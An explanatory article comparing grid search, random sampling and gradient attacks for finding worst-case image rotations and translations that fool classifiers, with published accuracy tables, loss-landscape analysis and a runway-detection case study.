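# Why grid search beats gradient attacks for worst-case rotations and translations

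## What is an adversarial rotation or translation, and how can one search for it?

An adversarial rotation or translation is a small turn or shift of an image that makes an image classifier give the wrong label. If a photograph of a dog is tilted by twelve degrees and moved three pixels to the left, it still plainly shows a dog, but a classifier that labelled the original correctly may mislabel the altered copy. Such changes can occur without an attacker, since cameras tilt and objects sit off-centre. In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) study a landing aid that uses a neural network to find the corners of the runway in the view from an aircraft, and they treat up to five degrees of roll as the effect of ordinary crosswind and light turbulence.

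*Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) found that slight combinations of shift, rotation and scaling changed the answers of convolutional networks, the usual image classifiers of the time, and looked for the smallest combination that changed them. *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, a 2017 workshop paper by Engstrom, Schmidt and colleagues, set limits on the angle and shift and looked for the worst transformation within them, which made the vulnerability an optimisation problem. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2019) extended the comparison of search methods and found that trying many angles and shifts exposes far more failures than the gradient methods that dominate other work on attacks.

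### Classifiers, loss and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image x and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Its prediction is the label with the highest probability. Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which are functions with many internal numbers (weights) that training adjusts using labelled examples. Much of the testing uses two datasets of small images. MNIST contains 28×28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes.

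The loss L(x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on an image x whose true label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training changes the classifier's weights to lower the average loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss on that image.

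High loss is an imperfect proxy for misclassification, because a classifier can have a higher loss on an image it gets right than on one it gets wrong. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.3 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine labels. Its answer is right, and the loss is 1.2. If it instead gives the true label 0.45 and one other label 0.55, its answer is wrong, but the loss is only 0.8. Searches that compare candidate images therefore need a rule for whether misclassification or high loss takes priority.

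*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes adversarial examples as inputs altered by "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" so that the model answers wrongly. If C(x) is the classifier's answer, then x′ is an adversarial example for x when C(x) = y, C(x′) ≠ y, and x′ looks like x. The last condition is hard to define precisely because nobody has a formula for "looks like".

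Researchers address this by specifying a threat model, the set of changes that the attacker or tester may make to an input. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) define such a set for each image and treat the attack as a search for the allowed change with the highest loss. A claim that a classifier is robust then has a definite meaning, but it applies only to the changes in that set.

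### Small for the eye, large for the pixels

The usual threat model lets every pixel change by a small amount. The list of changes, Δ, has one entry per pixel (or per colour value of a pixel). An ℓp norm measures the size of this list as (Σ|Δᵢ|^p)^(1/p). For p = 2 this is straight-line distance, and as p grows without limit it becomes the ℓ∞ norm, the size of the largest change to any single entry. An ℓp ball of radius ε around an image x contains every image x + Δ where Δ has size at most ε. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien and colleagues, 2022) uses the customary ℓ∞ limits of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.031 for CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

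Besides the ℓ∞ ball, they use a second threat model, which contains every image made by rotating x by an angle θ and then shifting it horizontally and vertically. They limit the rotation to 30 degrees and each shift to 3 pixels, as in the workshop paper by Engstrom and colleagues. This is a few-parameter threat model, meaning that a few numbers, here three, specify each allowed change. A change within the ℓ∞ ball has 784 free numbers for an MNIST image and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

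Neither set contains the other. No rotation or translation produces the faint speckle that fills an ℓ∞ ball, and even a slight one usually changes an image by far more than the ball allows. If a white vertical bar, 20 pixels tall and 3 wide, moves one pixel to the right on a black background, 20 pixels change from white to black and 20 from black to white. The ℓ∞ size of this change is 1, the largest possible value and more than three times the MNIST limit, though a person would hardly see that the bar had moved. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that this happens in images generally because neighbouring pixels differ sharply along the outlines of objects, so a one-pixel shift replaces the values there with very different ones.

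Rotation does the same thing unevenly, because a turn through θ moves a point at distance r from the centre by 2r·sin(θ/2). The middle of an MNIST image's border is 14 pixels from the centre, so a rotation of five degrees moves it a little over one pixel and a rotation of thirty degrees moves it about seven. In an image 300 pixels wide, five degrees moves the middle of the border by 13 pixels.

Rowe and colleagues checked this on the whole CIFAR-10 test set by scaling, rotating and shifting each image and measuring the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distance to the original. None of the transformed images fell within the usual limits on perturbation size. A classifier can therefore be fully robust inside its ℓp ball and still misclassify an image shifted by one pixel.

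Enlarging the ball would not help much, because pixel distance is a poor measure of how far an object has moved. Fawzi and Frossard illustrate this with a shape and two altered copies, one shifted slightly and the other turned and moved a long way. Neither copy overlaps the original, so both are the same ℓ2 distance from it. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (Barbany Mayor, 2020) plots the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances between a handwritten digit and shifted copies of it. Barbany Mayor argues that a good measure of similarity would stay near zero for small shifts, which neither distance does.

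### From three numbers to a new image

Put the origin of the coordinates at the centre of the image. A rotation by θ followed by a shift of (δu, δv) then moves the pixel at (u, v) to

u′ = u·cos θ − v·sin θ + δu

v′ = u·sin θ + v·cos θ + δv

With θ = 30° and a shift of (3, 0), for example, the pixel at (10, 0) goes to (11.66, 5). Write T(x; δu, δv, θ) for the image that results. The attacker's problem is

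max L(T(x; δu, δv, θ), y), over all δu, δv and θ within the limits.

The weights, the image and its label stay fixed. Only three numbers vary: two shifts, each from −3 to 3 pixels, and an angle from −30 to 30 degrees.

The position (11.66, 5) shows a practical difficulty. Pixels sit at whole-number positions, and after a rotation almost none of them land on one. Software deals with this by working backwards. For each pixel of the new image it undoes the shift and the rotation to find the spot in the original from which that pixel should take its value. The spot usually falls between four original pixels, and bilinear sampling takes a weighted average of the four, with more weight on the nearer ones. Suppose the spot is at column 10.3 and row 7.6. The pixel at column 10, row 8 gets weight 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, its neighbour at column 11, row 8 gets 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the two pixels in row 7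 get 0.28 and 0.12. The weights add up to 1. Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, write the rule for a spot at column a and row b as

V = Σₙ Σₘ Uₙₘ · max(0, 1 − |a − m|) · max(0, 1 − |b − n|)

where Uₙₘ is the original value in row n and column m. The two max terms are zero for every pixel a full step or more away, so at most four terms of the sum survive. Where the spot falls outside the original image, the software has to invent a value. Barbany Mayor fills the gap with black, which suits MNIST because its background is black anyway; Theau and Ducoffe mirror the image at its border so that the network does not see artificial black corners.

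Jaderberg and colleagues wanted a network that could learn to straighten its own input, so they needed a transformation with useful derivatives. Bilinear sampling provides these, whereas copying the nearest pixel gives a value that stays constant as the spot moves, then jumps when another pixel becomes the nearest. The bilinear weights change continuously with a and b, so each new pixel value has a slope with respect to the spot's position. At exactly a whole-number position the slope changes abruptly, and the software picks one of the available values. The position in turn depends smoothly on δu, δv and θ. The chain rule combines these slopes with the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, which is routine to compute for a neural network. The resulting gradient has three entries, which give how fast the loss rises per unit of each shift and per unit of angle. Engstrom and colleagues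 built their attack on this method.

### Three ways to search the box

A gradient attack uses those three slopes. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss when an attacker uses it. In the pixel setting Mądry and colleagues write one step as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sgn(∇L))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, α is the step size, and Π moves the result to the nearest point of the allowed set. For rotations and shifts, the same loop updates three parameters instead of the pixels. The attacker starts from a random angle and shift. At each step, the attacker transforms the image, computes the loss and its gradient, and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the loss. If a step takes the angle to 31 degrees, the projection sets it back to the limit of 30. In the workshop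 paper, the loop repeats 200 times.

This requires full access to the model, because computing the gradient means working backwards through every layer. Each step takes one forward pass (running the image through the network) and one backward pass, and the steps for one image must run in sequence because each starts where the last one ended.

Grid search needs no gradient. The tester picks evenly spaced values for each parameter, runs the image through the classifier under every combination, and keeps the most harmful transformation. Five values for each shift and 31 for the angle give 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 combinations. Within the box above, the shifts are −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 pixels, and the angles are two degrees apart. A test set of 10,000 images then takes 7.75 million forward passes, which is a lot but feasible, and the passes can run in parallel. Researchers choose the spacing to suit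 their available compute. Rowe and colleagues use 12 angles and 300 points, while the workshop paper used whole-pixel shifts and 100 angles, for 7 × 7 × 100 = 4,900 combinations.

The tester needs to see only the classifier's outputs. The predicted label alone can show that a fooling transformation exists, meaning an allowed transformation that changes the classifier's answer. Ranking the candidates also requires the probability of the true label. Barbany Mayor ranks transformations that cause a wrong answer above those that do not, and within each group ranks those with higher loss first. This avoids the problem in the ten-class example, where the classifier was right about the image with the higher loss.

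Grid search is feasible here only because there are so few parameters. Applied to the pixels of an MNIST image, with just two values per pixel, it would need 2^784 forward passes, a number with 237 digits. Pixel attacks therefore need a more efficient search method, which is how the habit of using gradients began.

Worst-of-k requires the least computation of the searches. The tester draws k transformations at random, each parameter uniformly between its limits, and keeps the worst. It needs the same access as grid search and takes k forward passes, so worst-of-10 does about one seventy-eighth of the work of the 775-point grid. This is little enough computation to run on every image during training, as Rowe and colleagues do. If the transformations that fool the model fill a fraction q of the box, then k draws hit at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. Ten draws succeed 89 per cent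 of the time when q is 0.2, and about 10 per cent of the time when q is 0.01.

The tester checks each fooling transformation by running it through the classifier, so none of these searches can report a false one. But any of them can miss a real one, because a gradient attack may stop climbing too early, a grid has gaps between its points, and random draws may be unlucky. The classifier's accuracy under any of these searches is therefore an upper limit on its true worst-case accuracy. When two searches run on the same classifier, images and box, the one that leaves the lower accuracy gives the closer estimate.

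## How much weaker is the gradient attack than grid search and random sampling?

One random rotation and shift per image lowers the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 classifier further than 200 steps of a gradient attack do. In the 2019 comparison by Engstrom and colleagues, the classifier labels 92.62 per cent of the unmodified test images correctly. Accuracy falls to 62.69 per cent under the gradient attack, 60.93 per cent under one random transformation, 20.13 per cent under the worst of ten random transformations, and 2.80 per cent under a grid search over 775 points.

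All these searches cover the same range as before, with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, each shift can be up to 24 pixels in an image 299 pixels wide.

Each gradient step is 0.01 times the parameter range. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) adopts this setting and gives it as 0.03 pixels and 0.3 degrees, a hundredth of the two limits. 200 steps of 0.3 degrees add up to 60 degrees, the full width of the allowed range, so the attack can reach any angle in that range if the gradient keeps pointing the same way.

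Dividing the accuracy each weaker search removes by the accuracy the grid removes makes the searches comparable across classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the gradient attack removes (92.62 − 62.69) / (92.62 − 2.80), or 33 per cent, of the accuracy the grid removes.

| Standard classifier, 2019 | Natural accuracy (%) | Worst-of-10 (%) | Gradient attack (%) | Grid accuracy (%) | Share of the grid's effect: worst-of-10 | Share of the grid's effect: gradient |
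|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.62 | 20.13 | 62.69 | 2.80 | 81% | 33% |
| ImageNet | 75.96 | 47.83 | 63.12 | 31.42 | 63% | 29% |

These accuracies come from convolutional networks of the late 2010s, mostly ResNets (deep networks with shortcut connections between layers), so they don't show how accurate current classifiers are. The searches may well rank the same way on newer networks, but that needs separate evidence.

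### The same ranking on thirteen classifiers

A 2017 version of the study covers thirteen classifiers, which differ in their training. The standard networks had the usual training for their dataset, which includes random shifts of up to 4 pixels for CIFAR-10 and random cropping for ImageNet. The "no crop" networks were trained without those shifts and crops. The "pixel-robust" networks were trained on adversarial examples from an ℓ∞ ball. The "augmented" networks were trained with every image randomly rotated and shifted, either within the attack box or within a wider one (up to 40 degrees, with shifts of up to 4 pixels, or 32 for ImageNet).

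| Classifier, 2017 | Natural (%) | One random draw (%) | Worst-of-10 (%) | Gradient attack (%) | Grid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.06 | 83.46 | 18.23 | 65.75 | 0.01 |
| MNIST, pixel-robust | 98.43 | 81.94 | 23.03 | 59.05 | 0.37 |
| MNIST, augmented | 99.07 | 98.62 | 95.55 | 96.68 | 73.36 |
| MNIST, augmented (wider) | 98.38 | 98.47 | 96.12 | 96.98 | 84.88 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62 | 60.76 | 35.36 | 59.98 | 8.08 |
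| CIFAR-10, no crop | 90.34 | 53.30 | 21.74 | 48.66 | 2.01 |
| CIFAR-10, pixel-robust | 80.21 | 59.79 | 23.43 | 36.64 | 7.20 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 90.25 | 91.09 | 80.50 | 85.17 | 59.87 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented (wider) | 89.55 | 91.40 | 81.01 | 85.47 | 62.42 |
| ImageNet, standard | 75.96 | 63.39 | 50.52 | 63.12 | 31.42 |
| ImageNet, no crop | 70.81 | 59.09 | 38.80 | 55.93 | 16.52 |
| ImageNet, augmented | 65.96 | 68.60 | 50.85 | 66.05 | 32.90 |
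| ImageNet, augmented (wider) | 66.19 | 67.58 | 51.86 | 66.14 | 33.86 |

Worst-of-10 lowers accuracy more than the gradient attack does in every row, but by only about one percentage point on the augmented MNIST networks.

Some of this version's figures differ from those of 2019. Its grid had 7 × 7 × 31 = 1,519 points, about twice as many as the 2019 grid, yet it left the standard CIFAR-10 classifier with 8.08 per cent accuracy, compared with 2.80 per cent in 2019. One possible reason is that the 2019 grid includes shifts of 1.5 pixels. Bilinear sampling blurs an image when it moves by half a pixel, whereas a whole-pixel shift without rotation leaves it sharp.

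Engstrom and colleagues also computed the worst-of-10 column differently here. They ran the whole grid, instead of making ten random draws, and counted the attack on an image as successful if at least a tenth of the grid points gave a wrong answer. If exactly a tenth of the points give a wrong answer, ten real draws would miss them all 35 per cent of the time. Ten draws would also sometimes find a wrong answer for an image with fewer such points, so the approximation can err in either direction.

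Random sampling does so well because, for many images, wrong answers are common enough on the grid that even a simple search can find one. Read the other way round, that column shows that at least a tenth of the grid gives a wrong answer for 65 per cent of the test images on the standard CIFAR-10 classifier and 49 per cent on the standard ImageNet classifier.

Fewer rotations and translations fool a classifier that has trained on rotated and shifted images. On the augmented CIFAR-10 network, worst-of-10 finds only 32 per cent of what the grid finds, and the gradient attack finds 17 per cent. Worst-of-10 lowers accuracy to 80.50 per cent. By the same counting rule, worst-of-100 would lower it to 69.82 per cent and worst-of-1000 to 62.11, still above the grid's 59.87. On the standard network, worst-of-100 already lowers accuracy to 15.26 per cent. Ten random draws are therefore a good way to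 show that a standard classifier is fragile, but they are poor evidence that an augmented one is robust.

Engstrom and colleagues also ran the grid with rotations alone (31 points) and with shifts alone (49 points). Rotations alone reduce the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 24.83 per cent, while the gradient attack, which can vary all three parameters, reduces it to 59.98 per cent. On the standard MNIST network, shifts alone reduce accuracy to 14.20 per cent, and the gradient attack reduces it to 65.75 per cent. For each of the thirteen classifiers, the better of these two small grids lowers accuracy more than the gradient attack does, and running both takes only 80 forward passes.

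### What the 200 steps add

The gradient attack starts from a random angle and shift, so the column for one random draw also shows approximately the accuracy before the first step. The difference between that column and the gradient column is the effect of the gradient steps.

Gradient ascent contributes 0.27 percentage points on the standard ImageNet classifier and, in the 2017 version, 0.78 points on the standard CIFAR-10 classifier. In the 2019 comparison, CIFAR-10 accuracy is 1.76 points higher after 200 steps than after one random draw. An ascent can end up worse than a random point because a fixed step can overshoot a peak, and because a higher loss does not always mean a wrong answer. Engstrom and colleagues do not describe a rule for keeping the most harmful transformation found during the ascent. Such a rule would prevent the attack from doing worse than its own starting points and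 would require no extra passes through the network.

The augmented ImageNet classifier has a natural accuracy of 65.96 per cent and an accuracy of 66.05 per cent under the gradient attack, so the attack did slightly worse than leaving every image unmodified. The classifier was trained on rotated and shifted images and gets 68.60 per cent right on random ones. The attack starts from that higher level and lowers accuracy by two and a half points, to about the natural accuracy. Grid search includes the unmodified image, so its result cannot exceed natural accuracy, and it reduces accuracy to 32.90 per cent, about half the natural figure. A tester who ran only the gradient attack would have reported that rotations and shifts do this classifier no harm.

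On MNIST, the gradient attack takes 18 points off the accuracy of the standard classifier and 23 off each of the pixel-robust ones. The larger drops may not mean that pixel-robust training makes the gradient over angle and shift more informative, because the pattern does not hold in a second set of MNIST networks from the same study, which have one extra layer of 1,024 units. The attack takes only 8 points off the pixel-robust network in this set (from 81.33 to 73.61 per cent), although natural accuracy and the results of the random draw and the grid are nearly the same as before. An attack whose strength depends this much on one layer is a bad way to compare classifiers, even where it lowers their accuracy.

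### Is the comparison fair?

These experiments used a basic gradient attack. In 2017, Engstrom and colleagues wrote that they planned to try stronger gradient attacks and random restarts. The 2019 paper reports no restarts, momentum or comparison of step sizes.

The released code does not supply the missing details of the gradient attack. MadryLab's *Adversarial rotations and translations for CIFAR10*, released with the 2019 paper, lists two methods for the spatial attack: "random" with ten tries and "grid" with 5 × 5 × 31 points. Its settings for PGD, with five steps, are for the pixel attack. Anyone who wants to reproduce the gradient column has to write the spatial gradient attack and choose the unspecified details themselves.

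A restart means running the attack again from another random point and keeping the worst result. Ten restarts that keep the most harmful point they pass would do at least as well as worst-of-10, since their starting points are ten random draws. But this would partly be random sampling, and it would take a lot of computation. Four runs of 200 steps already take 800 forward passes and 800 backward passes, which is more than the 775-point grid needs. Restarts could strengthen the case for the gradient attack only if each run were much shorter, say five or ten steps, and Engstrom and colleagues do not report such runs.

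Step size is a more serious objection. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, name the fixed step size as one of two main reasons why PGD can overestimate robustness to pixel changes. In one experiment they tried steps from a hundredth of the allowed ball's radius to twice the radius. The step Engstrom and colleagues used, a hundredth of each limit, corresponds to the smallest of these. When Croce and Hein compared three step sizes on 43 pixel-robust classifiers, with and without momentum, the version that was most often best used momentum and a step of a quarter of the radius. For rotations, that would be 7.5 degrees a step instead of 0.3. An attack with very short steps stops at the first local maximum it reaches, however low, while longer steps can jump past it, so the attack Engstrom and colleagues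 used may have been weaker than it had to be.

The loss is the other reason that Croce and Hein give. A network produces one score zᵢ for each label and converts the scores into probabilities pᵢ. With true label y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇L = (p_y − 1)·∇z_y + Σ pᵢ·∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong labels i.

If the classifier is almost certain of the right answer, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so all the terms in the gradient are nearly zero. Computers round very small numbers to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model on which this made PGD ineffective. Dividing the model's scores by a constant, which doesn't change its answers, restored much of the attack's strength. Their alternative loss compares differences between scores, so rescaling the scores doesn't affect it. Engstrom and colleagues give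 cross-entropy as the example of their loss and don't report trying another for the gradient attack over angle and shift.

Better tuning would probably not close the gap between the gradient attack and the grid, which is 60 points on the standard CIFAR-10 classifier. On the 43 pixel-robust classifiers, the most successful fixed-step version of the gradient attack left 54.84 per cent accuracy on average. The improved attack of Croce and Hein left 54.00 per cent with the same loss and 48.53 per cent with a new one. The better step size and loss together therefore gained about six points, roughly a tenth of the gap, though results for pixel attacks may not carry over to angles and shifts.

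Yang and colleagues trained their own networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and confirmed that grid search finds more adversarial examples than the other methods. Their 775-point grid lowered accuracy from 92.11 to 9.52 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 95.48 to 18.85 per cent on SVHN. When they repeated some of the experiments with 7,500 points, accuracy fell only slightly further, so the coarser grid seems to come close to the true worst case, at least for this range of rotations and translations.

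The same paper's training results are the best evidence for the gradient attack. Yang and colleagues searched for a harmful transformation of each training image and penalised the network for giving different outputs on the original and the transformed copy. On CIFAR-10, the network reached a grid accuracy of 77.80 per cent when the search used five gradient steps, and 75.9 per cent when it used worst-of-10 with the same penalty. On SVHN the two were almost level, at 92.32 and 92.04 per cent. A search can apparently be good enough for training but not for testing, probably because training repeats the search on every pass through the data and benefits from any transformation that is harder than average, while a test has to find the worst transformation for each image.

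### A stronger gradient attack on a runway detector

The improved attack of Croce and Hein is called Auto-PGD, or APGD, and it deals with several of the objections at once. Write f for the quantity to maximise, xₖ for the current point and η for the step size, with Π as before. One step is then

z = Π(xₖ + η·∇f(xₖ))

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + 0.75·(z − xₖ) + 0.25·(xₖ − xₖ₋₁))

The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second takes three quarters of that step and adds a quarter of the previous move as momentum, which can carry the search across a small dip.

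The first steps are very long, twice the radius of the ball in the pixel setting. At fixed checkpoints, the first after 22 per cent of the steps, APGD halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised f, or if the best value has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size did not change there. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far. The user chooses only the number of steps.

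In August 2026, Theau and Ducoffe of Airbus published a test of APGD over a few parameters, on a task other than classification. In their landing aid, a neural network finds the runway's four corners, and a geometric solver then computes the aircraft's position from the corners' locations in the image and on the ground. The attacker tries to maximise the distance between the computed and true positions, and an error above 1,000 metres counts as a failure. The tests used 100 randomly chosen images from LARDv2, a collection of runway images taken during approach and landing.

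In the first experiment, the attacker controls only the camera's roll angle, within ranges that grow from ±2 to ±30 degrees. APGD, a gradient attack with momentum and an adaptive step size, did not beat random search. GeoRobust, a global search method that keeps dividing the range into smaller pieces, caused the most failures in every range. APGD's result is surprising because the search has only one dimension, and a few dozen evenly spaced angles would cover the whole range.

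In the second experiment, the attacker also controlled the image's contrast, and APGD fell behind random search. Theau and Ducoffe then fixed the limits at ±10 degrees of roll and contrast factors from 0.7 to 1.4, and gave each method up to five seconds per image. APGD's median error levelled off at around 500 metres, half the failure threshold, while GeoRobust's passed 1,000 metres within two seconds.

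A third experiment measured how much roll it takes to make the system fail on 90 per cent of images. With GeoRobust, it took about 15 degrees when the runway was less than 2,600 metres away, and about 30 degrees at medium and long range. With APGD, the system did not reach that failure rate at most distances, even at the experiment's limit of 45 degrees. An engineer who relied on APGD would have overestimated how much roll the landing aid can tolerate.

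The usual solver has no usable derivatives, so Theau and Ducoffe used a differentiable substitute for the gradient attack. A poor substitute could have sent APGD in the wrong direction, so they compared the two solvers on 1,000 images. Given the true runway corners, both had a median error of 2.2 per cent of the distance, or about 70 metres. Given the corners that the network predicted, the median errors were 5.9 and 6.8 per cent (201 and 238 metres). Theau and Ducoffe conclude that APGD failed because of the shape of the loss, not the solver.

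The check supports them only in part. It shows that the two solvers usually give similar positions, but APGD depends on the slopes of the substitute. The substitute also made large errors on some images, which raised its mean error on predicted corners to 58.6 per cent despite the low median. An attack tries to find large errors, so the substitute could still account for some of APGD's weakness.

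Two other features of the landing aid make it harder to attack with gradients than a classifier. It uses whichever runway detection has the highest confidence, so its output jumps when another detection takes the lead. When the network finds no runway, or fewer than four corners, Theau and Ducoffe enter a fixed error of 5,000 metres. A constant has no slope, so the gradient can't guide APGD toward such a failure, while a random search can find one by chance. Theau and Ducoffe do not state how many angles the random search tried, so it is hard to compare how much computation the two methods need. Momentum and an adaptive step did not overcome the gradient attack's weakness in this system. Whether they would on the classifiers of 2019 remains untested, although APGD has been freely available since 2020 and the experiment would be small.

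Research on newer kinds of model has a larger gap. No other comparison of gradient and random search over rotations or shifts seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026 for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, or for vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words.

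## What does the loss look like as an image is rotated and shifted?

To find out why the gradient attack does so badly, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss landscapes of five random images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each plot shows the classifier's loss on one image as the height of a surface over two of the three transformation parameters, the angle and the left-right shift.

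The surfaces are non-concave, with many local maxima of low value. Those for MNIST have fewer peaks but large flat regions.

### Low peaks and flat regions

When the loss has many low local maxima, a gradient attack that takes short steps stops at a nearby one, where the classifier may still be correct. Taking more steps of the same size doesn't help.

Where the loss is flat, as happens when a classifier is almost certain of the right answer, the slope is close to zero and gives the attack little guidance. If the attack's step is proportional to the slope, it hardly moves. If the step has a fixed length, the attack moves, but its direction depends on tiny local differences that may have nothing to do with where the loss is high.

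Plateaus and low peaks need different fixes. Fixed-length steps or a rescaled loss can carry an attack across a plateau if the faint slope points the right way, but neither gets it off a low peak. For that, the attack needs a new starting point or a step long enough to reach another hill. Recording the loss during the attack would distinguish the two problems, because the loss rises and then stalls on a low peak but barely changes on a plateau. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss surfaces without the attack's paths across them, so they inferred their explanation of the failure from the shape of the surfaces. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only fifteen images, with no count of the peaks.

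The surfaces also omit the vertical shift. At a point that looks like a local maximum when only the angle and horizontal shift vary, shifting the image vertically may still increase the loss. An attack on all three parameters could therefore escape some of the local maxima that the surfaces show.

### Fooling angles come in separate intervals

Engstrom and colleagues also took 50 random images from each dataset, rotated each one through the 31 angles of the rotation grid, and marked the angles at which the classifier was wrong. The classifier could get an image wrong over one range of angles, right over the next, and wrong again after that.

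This gives firmer evidence of multiple peaks than the look of a surface does. Take the margin, the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the true label, which is positive exactly where the answer is wrong. A function with a single peak can be positive on only one unbroken interval. Two fooling intervals with right answers between them therefore mean that the margin has at least two peaks. (Cross-entropy follows the margin only roughly, as the ten-class example showed.)

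Separate intervals of wrong answers aren't enough to defeat a gradient attack, because the attack succeeds if it climbs to the top of either one. It fails when it gets stuck at a peak where the answer is still right, and a chart of right and wrong answers doesn't show those peaks.

The chart shows that correct results at two angles don't guarantee correct results between them. A classifier that is right at 10 and 20 degrees may still be wrong at 15, and passing at both ends of the range is little evidence that it is right at the angles in between. A tester also can't reliably find the smallest angle that fools the classifier by repeatedly halving an interval.

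### A worked example with one angle

Suppose the only parameter is an angle between −30 and 30 degrees, and the classifier is wrong only between 11 and 15 degrees. The loss rises from 10 degrees to a peak at 13, then falls until 16. Outside this range, the loss is flat or has lower peaks.

Gradient ascent with small steps succeeds only if it starts on the hill in the loss that contains the wrong answer. That hill covers 6 of the 60 degrees, so a random start succeeds 10 per cent of the time. An attack that starts at 9 degrees is only two degrees from a wrong answer, but the loss there is either flat or rises in the other direction.

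A random angle falls in the four-degree fooling interval with probability 4/60, or 6.7 per cent. If q is the share of allowed transformations that fool the classifier, k independent draws all miss with probability (1 − q)^k, so a worst-of-k attack succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. Here q is 4/60, so ten random angles succeed with probability 1 − (56/60)^10, or 50 per cent. A grid with two-degree spacing always succeeds, because a four-degree interval must contain at least one of its points.

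| Search | Success rate | Passes through the network |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient ascent of 200 steps | 10% | 200 forward, 200 backward |
| Ten random angles | 50% | 10 forward |
| Grid, two degrees apart | 100% | 31 forward |

Following the gradient from one random starting angle raises the chance of success from 6.7 to 10 per cent, because the attack can start anywhere on the hill, which is one and a half times as wide as the fooling interval. Without the gradient, the angle has to fall within the fooling interval itself. Trying nine more random angles raises the chance far more. The gradient attack would match ten random angles only if the hill were about 30 degrees wide, half the whole range. On a smooth surface with one broad peak, it would easily do better than random sampling.

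The grid's success also depends on that width. If the interval of angles that fool the model were one degree wide and randomly placed, the same grid would hit it half the time, and at least one of ten random angles would hit it 15 per cent of the time.

An image like this is harder to fool than most. Under random rotations alone, the standard CIFAR-10 classifier of Engstrom and colleagues is wrong 24.6 per cent of the time, and at least one of the 31 grid angles fools it on 75.3 per cent of the images. (Both figures include images that the classifier gets wrong without any rotation.) Dividing the first figure by the second shows that the classifier gets a vulnerable image wrong over about a third of the range on average, or 20 degrees. If q is one third, at least one of ten random angles fools the classifier 98 per cent of the time.

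### Why ten tries work on some images and miss others

The share q varies widely between images. Engstrom and colleagues counted how many grid points fool the classifier for each correctly classified test image. For most images only a few do, but for a sizeable minority at least a fifth do. On MNIST with both rotations and shifts, about 10 per cent of the correctly classified images are in that minority. Unlike the loss surfaces, this count covers all three parameters and the whole test set.

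If a fraction q = 0.2 of an image's possible rotations and shifts fool the classifier, 14 random draws are enough for a 95 per cent chance of finding one that does. With q = 0.01, it takes 299 draws. If only one of the 775 grid points fools the classifier, q is about 0.0013, and ten draws succeed about 1 per cent of the time.

We can use the published accuracies to check how uneven the shares are. Accuracy under one random draw is the average of 1 − q over all images. If every image had the same q, accuracy under worst-of-10 would be the tenth power of that average.

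| Classifier, 2019 | One random draw (%) | Worst-of-10 if q were equal (%) | Worst-of-10, measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 94.23 | 55.2 | 73.32 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 60.93 | 0.7 | 20.13 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 90.92 | 38.6 | 79.92 |
| ImageNet, standard | 63.39 | 1.0 | 47.83 |

Measured accuracy is much higher in every row because on many images the extra draws rarely change the result. For example, if one image has q = 0.5 and another has q = 0.01, ten draws almost always fool the classifier on the first, usually within two tries, but fail nine times in ten on the second. If both images had the average, q = 0.255, ten draws would fool the classifier on each of them 95 per cent of the time.

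The classifier gets 24 per cent of the ImageNet test images wrong before any transformation, which explains some of the unevenness but not most of it. Even if those images failed under every transformation and the rest all failed under the same share of transformations, worst-of-10 would leave the standard ImageNet classifier with about 12 per cent accuracy, far below the measured 47.83 per cent.

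Grid search lowers the standard MNIST classifier's accuracy to 26.02 per cent. For nearly half of the digits, the grid finds a transformation that fools the classifier, while ten random draws find none. The same is true of only 16 or 17 per cent of images for the standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers.

The share of grid points that fool the model is an imperfect estimate of q. With five values for each shift, 16 of the 25 combinations have at least one shift at its limit, while a random draw almost never has a shift exactly at its limit. If the largest shifts do the most harm, the grid overestimates q.

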